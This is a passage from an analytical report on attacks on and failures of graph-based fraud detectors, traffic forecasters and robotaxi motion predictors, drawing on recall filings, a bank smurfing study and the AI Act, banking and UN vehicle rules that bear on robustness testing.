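The paper also doesn't report how many honest users the model wrongly flagged. It reports average precision, which is closely related to PR-AUC and depends on how common fraud is among the users tested. One of the older models had an AUC of 78.0% and an average precision of 79.1%, which would be impossible if only 0.33% of users were fraudsters. At that fraud rate, the highest average precision possible with that AUC is about 78%, which a model would reach by ranking 78% of fraudsters above every honest user and the rest below every honest user. The live test almost certainly covered a group with far more fraud, so precision among ordinary customers would be lower.

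Experts confirm the graph model's high-risk classifications, but not matches with a rule or blacklist. An honest customer is therefore presumably more likely to lose access because of a crude rule than because of the GNN, though the paper doesn't count either kind of mistake. The experts' decisions are then used to update the model and the rules, but fraudsters missed by both the model and the rules never reach an expert.

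### Payments just below an alert threshold

Criminals respond to limits they know about. A 1970 US law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and by the mid-1980s criminals were splitting large sums to stay below that figure. Congress outlawed the practice, known as structuring or smurfing, in 1986. Banks now also set their own alert thresholds and keep them secret, but a dishonest employee could reveal them.

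*Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2025) looked for signs of such a leak at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. The thresholds it studied are simple rules, not GNNs. But splitting a payment also changes the payment graph, because it replaces one edge with several edges for smaller amounts. The Delft attack on multigraphs did not include this change.

Nobody can observe how payments would look if launderers ignored the threshold, so the method estimates it. This estimate is the counterfactual distribution:

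1. Sort the payments into bins by size on a logarithmic scale, with one boundary exactly at the threshold.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the bins well below and well above the threshold, and extend it through the zone in between.
3. Add the surplus of payments just below the threshold to the shortfall above it.
4. Repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data, and report smurfing only if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

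The third step is

$$\zeta = \sum_{\text{below}} (n_i - \hat{n}_i) + \sum_{\text{above}} (\hat{n}_i - n_i)$$

where n is the share of payments observed in a bin and n̂ is the share the curve predicts. Suppose the curve puts 30% of payments in the part of the zone below the threshold and 10% in the part above it, but the bank observes 30.8% and 9.6%. Then ζ is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 percentage points.

The method assumes that launderers don't split the very largest payments and that they keep the pieces close to the threshold. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither assumption. The zone starts at 37% of the threshold. If the threshold were €10,000, the zone would start at about €3,700, and thirty payments of €1,000 used to launder €30,000 would fall outside it.

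The researchers split some payments in simulated data to find out how much smurfing the method could detect. The table shows ζ in percentage points, and the zone ends at about seven times the threshold.

| Type of payment | Simulated, none split | Simulated, 0.1% split | Simulated, 0.5% split | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 a year | −0.46 | −0.15 | 1.05 | −3.22 |
| About 250,000 a year | −0.02 | 0.30 | 1.50 | −0.27 |

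The method detected splitting of 0.5% of payments in both simulated datasets. It detected splitting of 0.1% of payments only in the larger dataset, in two of the three settings tried. On the bank's real payments from 2019, it found no evidence of smurfing in any setting.

This is fairly reassuring for the larger group, but the stated detection limit looks too optimistic for the smaller one. The simulated payments followed a smooth bell curve on the logarithmic scale, while the real ones evidently fitted the estimated curve much less well, since ζ was −3.22 instead of near zero. In the simulation, splitting 0.5% of payments raised ζ by about 1.5. The same rise in the real data would have left ζ at about −1.7, and the method would have reported nothing.

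Jensen and colleagues could run a second test on the smaller group because the bank later abolished that threshold. They compared payments in the month before the change with those in the same period a year later and found no significant difference. But at the 2019 rate, a month contains only about 4,200 payments. With two samples that small, their test usually needs a gap of about three percentage points between the cumulative distributions to find a significant difference, so it could easily miss smurfing on the scale of the simulations.

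Jensen works for the bank. The researchers have published their code, but the data are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The null result also covers only one way of evading one kind of rule, and the bank runs other rules and models that can flag payments below the threshold.

Neither study documents a criminal deliberately attacking a GNN. The WeChat Pay fraudsters come closest, because graph models were scoring them, but a fraudster trying only to avoid the blacklists and rules might behave the same way. To confirm an attack, a payment company would need to show that particular payments lowered an account's score and that the criminal made them for that purpose. Real criminals mostly have other reasons for paying people, unlike the simulated gangs in the earlier experiments, which made payments only to lower their scores.

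### A handcart full of phones

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert faked a traffic jam on Google Maps by pulling 99 phones along the street in a handcart. The map service registered the phones as slow cars.

A person walking at 5 km/h covers 2.5 km in half an hour, or 25 to 50 road segments in Google's travel-time model. The stunt doesn't prove that a GNN made a wrong forecast, because a map can show current traffic in red without a forecast.

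Falsifying traffic data with a handcart is also fairly easy to detect, because a company can look for 99 phones that stay within a metre of each other. Recreating the congestion-shaped attack from the earlier experiments would require false speeds on several neighbouring stretches of road, and phones spread over that area would be harder to recognise as a group.

### When robotaxis predicted the wrong movement

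Robotaxi companies report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, in recall reports they write themselves. Such a recall usually means new software for every car in the fleet, which the company has often installed before filing the report.

In March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then a robotaxi company in San Francisco, hit the back of an articulated city bus, which had two sections connected by a joint. The car's software had tracked both sections until the bus pulled out in front of it and the rear section hid the front one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and the rear would follow, although the bus was slowing down. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* gives the impact speed as about 10 mph and describes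 the bus's behaviour as reasonable and predictable.

This was a missing-data problem, but it differed from the one caused by dead road sensors in the earlier tests. The software filled the gap with a plausible guess and gave that guess more weight than what the car could still see. Braking for the visible half of the bus would have been a better rule.

Nine months later in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake, whereas two human drivers might have made different ones. If an attacker finds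 a movement that misleads one car, it will probably mislead the rest of the fleet until the company changes the software.

In Zoox's case, in Las Vegas in April 2025, a car edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The robotaxi made what NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into its lane. It planned its path accordingly and couldn't avoid a collision when the car stayed put. The planner could have allowed for a stop if the software had rated one as reasonably likely. Research commonly scores predictions by the average error of the best predicted path, which doesn't reveal this overconfidence.

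Zoox found by simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, so a test on slow city streets would have missed it. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 mph but 25 metres from 45 mph. Zoox stopped all its driverless cars after the crash, then let them return to areas with lower speeds two days later while it worked on the software. This was a sensible fallback because the company already knew that the fault occurred only at higher speeds.

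Predicting a danger that isn't there has also hurt people. In March 2025, Zoox filed a recall because its software "may have incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA lists four collisions to which Zoox vehicles contributed, three of which caused injuries. All four involved vulnerable road users, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Some people behind a robotaxi therefore have no car body to protect them, unlike those in the simulated cars of the earlier planner tests.

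### School buses and a disputed fix

A change to one part of a driving system can cause errors in another part that worked before. Waymo's software included a feature to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. The software then treated some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the cars drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records 12 police citations and no collisions related to this behaviour.

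The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. A test comparing predicted paths with real ones could have shown an improvement but missed this failure, which appeared only when the rule about priority vehicles used the prediction.

Waymo installed a correction in all its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 illegal passes by late January, some of them after the correction. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents on 12 and 14 January, the second of which involved a bus on a special-needs route.

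In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations happened after Waymo said every car had the new software. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

The fix may have prevented many incidents even though most came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and perhaps 37 school weeks passed between then and the inquiry. If the fix had cut weekly incidents by three quarters, slightly more than half of the total would still have happened afterwards. The later incidents do show that the fix was incomplete or that the cars had another fault with similar results.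 NHTSA is trying to identify the causes.

### Closed lanes, floodwater and people out of sight

Waymo has had more persistent trouble with closed freeway lanes. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

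Closing a lane should remove an edge from the lane graph, so a car with an outdated graph might treat the lane as open, though the filing does not establish that this happened. The Phoenix closures were planned, so information about them existed before the cars arrived. Waymo responded in part by improving how it identifies such closures beforehand and by making its cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

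By the end of June, all of Waymo's driverless cars had the new software. But in November, California barred them from its freeways after they repeatedly drove into active construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a new recall over closed lanes, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy. The recall covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

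Waymo's other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. As with Cruise's bus, the problem began when the car lost sight of something relevant. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* describes a similar problem in June 2026, when a Zoox car drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked with cones.

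On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possibly impassable water on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, and slowed down but kept driving. The same day, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, partly by changing their maps. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it submitted *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) to NHTSA in May. Better motion prediction wouldn't have helped, because the mistake came after the car had detected the water.

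Prediction also can't do much about a person the sensors have not yet detected. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and its estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

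According to Waymo, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child. For a given rate of braking, the distance needed to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of the two speeds. Since 17² − 6² = 253, or about 16², a car that began braking at the same point from 16 mph would have stopped roughly at the point of impact. A car's speed past a row of parked vehicles outside a school can therefore matter more than any prediction it makes there. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they follow the speed limits.

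Some disruptions affect many cars at once. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Testing a single car at a dark junction wouldn't show what happens when a whole fleet needs help in the same hour.

### What the filings leave out

The number of vehicles in a recall includes all the cars that ran the affected software, whether or not they failed.

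| Recall | Vehicles covered | Events described |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | 300 | 1 collision |
| Waymo, towed pickup | 444 | 2 collisions |
| Zoox, car in a driveway | 270 | 1 collision |
| Waymo, school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations |
| Waymo, flooded road | 3,791 | 1 entry |
| Waymo, freeway construction | 3,871 | 13 entries |

None of these six filings names the type of model involved. NHTSA's form has a box for the cause of the defect, but in five cases the company left it blank or entered "not reported". Zoox mostly repeated its description of the defect there, so it is unclear whether the GNN its engineers were developing was already running in Las Vegas. These cases show that hidden vehicles, odd shapes and closed lanes cause failures, but not whether a GNN would do better or worse than another network.

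The filings also don't include how often the software handled the same situation correctly, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Waymo has said its cars meet thousands of school buses every week. If that means 2,000 a week, the 12 citations over about seven weeks come to about one per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, a test with 500 school buses would show no failures about two times in three. The true rate must be higher, because police don't issue a citation for every illegal pass.

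Some failures are also much easier to discover than others. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record every car that passes them illegally. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025 because of media reports (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025). Waymo found an earlier case through its own monitoring, but a wrong prediction that only slightly delays a lane change will probably never reach a regulator. The public record is therefore biased towards failures that were filmed or ended in a collision.

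None of the six filings describes a deliberate attack, but it isn't clear that they would reveal one. If a driver crept out of a driveway to mislead a robotaxi, the report could look just like the one from Las Vegas. To identify an attack, an investigator would need the car's recorded predictions, with their probabilities, and evidence of the other driver's intent.

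## What laws and standards require

None of the main laws and standards for banks, road operators and carmakers states how many misleading payments or false sensor readings a model must withstand. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires some AI systems to resist faults and attacks, but it does not cover most fraud detectors, traffic forecasts or self-driving cars.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

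The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

Paragraph 4 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system itself or its surroundings, which its provider may achieve with a backup or fail-safe plan. Dead road sensors and blank fields in bank records are clearly such faults. Paragraph 5 requires the provider, where appropriate, to take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err. The article doesn't mention graphs, but a payment made only to lower a fraud score is such an input.

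Paragraph 5 begins with "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but a mule who pays a dentist from his own account is authorised to do so. A provider could therefore argue that such payments are ordinary use. That argument would probably fail, because the later passage on misleading inputs is not limited to unauthorised third parties.

The article sets no minimum scores. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so providers at first decide for themselves what is appropriate. They must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 of the Act also requires them to state the level of robustness they tested for. A provider could presumably report a test that rerouted payments at random, which did much less damage in the Delft experiments than choosing the changes carefully.

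These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

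A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption suits graph models badly because a bank's customers, payments and fraudsters can all change while the design of its GNN stays the same. The amendments also leave unclear whether retraining on new data counts as a design change.

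### How each use escapes it

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except for systems that detect financial fraud. A model that only scores payments for fraud doesn't assess creditworthiness, so it would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception. The exception matters for systems that both assess creditworthiness and detect fraud. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Commission limits the exception to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection, and that checks for money laundering don't qualify. Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that those checks usually fall outside point 5(b) anyway, unless the same system is also meant for credit scoring.

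A bank can still bring its fraud model under the Act unintentionally. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat several AI systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. If a bank uses its mule scores in loan decisions, the GNN that produces them may become part of a high-risk system. The classification wouldn't change if an analyst checked the result.

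The line between high-risk and other systems is hard to defend from the customer's point of view. In an example published by the European Commission, a tool that flags applications for public benefits as possible fraud is high-risk because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A flag on a bank account can similarly delay somebody's wages, but the bank's tool is not high-risk. Systems that manage health-insurance claims are not high-risk either, so a detector like the one MonTi attacked would probably not be high-risk.

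The Annex III entry relevant to traffic forecasting covers safety components in the management of road traffic. The draft guidelines exclude systems that only analyse traffic flow but include those that monitor traffic and adjust traffic lights. Even these are covered only if the user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that a member state has identified as critical. The entry therefore does not cover a navigation app's arrival-time predictions or a robotaxi company's route planning.

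The July amendments make this less certain, because they count any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component. The Commission's draft, published two months earlier, counts only systems that directly protect the infrastructure. Under the draft, providers should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so the article that recommends backups might not apply to an operator that already has a good one.

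Cars are exempt from Article 15 for a different reason. Motor vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) of the Act exempts that section from almost all of the Act's rules, including Article 15. Article 15 therefore won't start applying to self-driving cars in August 2028. Lawmakers expect to add matching requirements to vehicle legislation "in due course", but they haven't given a date. Meanwhile, a new Article 60a lets member states allow road tests that check a vehicle's AI against those requirements.

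### What banks have to show

On 17 April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance also replaces a separate statement on models for detecting money laundering. It is not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

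The guidance is aimed mostly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models other than generative AI and AI agents, so it applies to a GNN for fraud detection. It excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis. A bank that worked like WeChat Pay would therefore apply the guidance to its graph model but not to its blacklist, even though the blacklist blocks people without an expert's review.

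Its advice on testing addresses some of the failures described earlier. Under it, banks should test models on data from outside the training period, validate them before first use, and watch for changes in clients, data and markets. Following this advice might have prepared a bank for the closure of the Bitcoin dark market. Banks should also have independent experts challenge each model, and should validate models they buy even if the vendor withholds the code.

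However, the advice on testing and validation doesn't mention criminals who adapt to the model. It relies heavily on "outcomes analysis", which compares predictions with what later happened. Fraud can take months to come to light, so a successful attack leaves very little evidence for this analysis. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that US supervisors plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

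EU payment law is binding but doesn't prescribe tests for models either. Technical standards under the second Payment Services Directive require banks to monitor payments and consider factors including the amount and known fraud scenarios. If a bank refuses a payment, the directive requires it to tell the customer and, where possible, give the reason and explain how to correct any factual error behind the refusal. In the earlier example, the bank would have to notify customers about each of the nearly 5,000 extra legitimate payments it stopped every day after the attack.

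It can be hard for a bank to explain a graph model's decision to a customer. In the four-account example, account A looked suspicious mainly because of accounts B and C, and the bank can't simply tell A's owner about transactions in those accounts. Anti-money-laundering law also forbids a bank from revealing that it has reported a customer.

The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to use AI but requires meaningful human intervention in decisions such as refusing a new customer. Data-protection law gives people the right to contest fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Such decisions could well include freezing an account, but probably not declining a card payment that goes through on the second attempt.

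### What carmakers have to show

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two texts that form the first global rules for fully driverless systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, binds manufacturers in countries that apply it. It covers the approval of cars, buses, lorries and other vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to turn into national law. The United States doesn't take part in the UN approval system, so only the Global Technical Regulation could lead to a US rule.

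Both rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The manufacturer must also have a system for managing safety, test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after launch (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules depend more on such evidence than on strict test methods and pass marks.

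The Las Vegas crash shows how a safety case could work. Suppose a developer claims that its robotaxi will avoid a car edging out of a driveway:

1. The argument is that the software gives a reasonable probability to the car stopping, and that the planner leaves room for it.
2. The evidence is a set of simulations and track tests.
3. A reviewer notices that all the tests took place below 40 mph, while the claim covers every road the robotaxi uses.
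4. The developer must test at higher speeds or limit the claim, and the robotaxi, to slower roads.

Zoox effectively took the last step after its crash, but a good reviewer might have asked for it beforehand. The weakness is that the developer writes the argument and selects the evidence, so it could report only average errors. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft UN guidance covers critical situations, failures and the credibility of simulations, but adds no new obligations.

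UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, is also binding where countries apply it, including in the EU. It requires manufacturers to manage the risk of cyberattacks throughout a vehicle's life. Its list of threats includes false messages that make it seem that many more vehicles are on the road. In a graph of the scene, the nonexistent vehicles would be false nodes. No other text discussed here comes as close to describing a change to a graph. But the regulation is about attacks on electronics and data, not physical maneuvers such as a driver swerving to mislead a robotaxi.

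ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Cruise's collision with the half-hidden bus is a clear example, because the software worked as designed. The standard leaves cyberattacks to other documents, but neither it nor those documents clearly cover a driver who deliberately misleads the car. Developers should probably treat this as unusual driving under ISO 21448, since the car needs the same safety margin whatever the other driver intends.

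ISO/PAS 8800 extends this safety work to AI, including how developers choose training data and gather evidence about a model. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address but doesn't set a minimum level of driving performance. All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

| Text | Binding? | Closest it comes to a changed graph |
|---|---|---|
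| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties start | Poisoned data and misleading inputs |
| US guidance on models | No | Changes in clients, data and markets |
| EU payment rules | Yes | Known fraud scenarios |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes, where a country applies it | Whatever the safety case covers |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | Yes, where a country applies it | False messages and invented vehicles |
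| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Not by themselves | Unusual situations and unsuitable data |

### Requirements that follow from the failures

The following six requirements are inferences from the experiments and incidents described earlier. None of the laws and standards above contains them in this form, but operators could adopt them without waiting for a new law.

1. State which changes to the graph the system must withstand. For a bank, these might be the payments and new accounts that one gang could afford. Both a certificate and an attack test are meaningless without such a list. As the Delft experiments showed, a list that is too long can also do harm.
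2. Measure errors at the accounts, roads or vehicles that a change affects, as well as on average.
3. Test against an attacker who knows the defence. The attacker should also be allowed to keep trying, as real criminals do after a declined payment.
4. Prepare a fallback for missing data, and decide in advance when it takes over. The decision should depend on losses near the forecast, not across the whole network.
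5. Limit what the system can do without review. A bank could hold a payment automatically but require an analyst's approval to close an account. Nobody can review a car's prediction in time, so the limits there have to apply to speed and distance.
6. Retest after every change to the model, its data sources or the software that uses its output. Waymo's trouble with school buses began when an existing rule met a new prediction method. For a bank, this means retesting after an update, not after every payment.

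The next table applies them to one failure in each use.

| Use | Failure | Test | Requirement | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | A mule's score drops after payments to honest accounts | One gang adds, splits and reroutes payments within a budget in euros | A maximum share of missed mules at the bank's own alert threshold | US guidance on testing and monitoring models |
| Traffic forecasting | False readings create a jam on one corridor | An attacker who knows the detector targets individual corridors | A maximum error on the corridor, low enough not to divert traffic | Article 15, if a critical operator uses the forecast to control traffic lights |
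| Motion prediction | The software is too sure that another car will keep moving | Other vehicles stop, hide or drive deceptively at every permitted speed, with the planner running | No avoidable collision when the likeliest prediction is wrong | The safety case under the UN driverless rules |

The fraud row needs a second limit, on honest payments blocked, because a bank could otherwise pass by blocking nearly everyone. The motion prediction test needs a limit on unnecessary hard braking for the same reason.

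### From a spoofed corridor to a threshold

Zhang's case study, in which false readings made a clear freeway look jammed, can serve as an example for the middle row. The first step is to decide what counts as harm. For a navigation app, harm could reasonably mean that the false forecast sends drivers onto a slower road.

Let L be the length of the corridor in miles, v its true speed in mph, and T the time in minutes that the alternative route takes. The app changes route when the forecast speed falls below 60L/T. The largest error it can tolerate is therefore

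$$e_{\max} = v - \frac{60L}{T}$$

The corridor is five miles long and traffic is moving at 68.1 mph. If the alternative route takes six minutes, the app diverts drivers when the forecast falls below 50 mph, so the forecast can be up to 18.1 mph too low without diverting them. If the alternative takes five minutes, the forecast can be only 8.1 mph too low.

| Forecaster in the case study | Forecast too low by | Six-minute alternative | Five-minute alternative |
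|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.1 mph | Fails | Fails |
| Trained on the attack | 14.2 mph | Passes | Fails |
| With detector added | 7.8 mph | Passes | Passes |

A forecaster can therefore be good enough for one road but not for another. A single threshold for a whole city would be too strict in some places and too loose in others, so the operator should calculate a separate threshold for each corridor.

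One successful defence isn't enough to pass, either. In Zhang's longest attack, the average error was 23.8 mph even with the detector, over both limits. A tester should therefore run strong attacks at many places and times. If an attack causes no failures in 299 independent, randomly chosen cases, the tester can be 95% confident that it would succeed in fewer than 1% of cases, though a better attack might succeed more often.

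The forecaster also has to recognise real jams. Suppose the freeway really has slowed to 31 mph and the app dismisses the readings as false. Each driver who stays on it loses 3.7 minutes compared with the six-minute alternative. If the app instead believes a false jam, each diverted driver loses 1.6 minutes. When the app sees a suspicious slowdown, ignoring it saves time on average only if the probability that it is false exceeds

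$$\frac{3.7}{3.7 + 1.6} \approx 70\%$$

Attacks are presumably much rarer than jams, so the app should overrule the sensors only on strong evidence from the detector. The acceptance test should therefore include real crashes and sudden closures, and set a separate limit on how many of them the forecaster may miss.

At present, the company behind the navigation app would set both limits, because the Act's high-risk duties don't cover its forecasts. A robotaxi operator would also set its own limits and could use its safety case to argue that detours onto city streets are safe. If a critical road authority used the forecaster to control traffic lights, the provider would have to choose an "appropriate level" under Article 15. The authority could demand a stricter level in its contract.

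A detour can also do harm beyond the time it adds. A company might accept one that takes only a minute and a half longer but sends hundreds of cars past a school. The road authority is better placed to set the limit because it also answers to the people who live along the detour. Where the authority owns the sensors, it could make the limit a condition of using the data.
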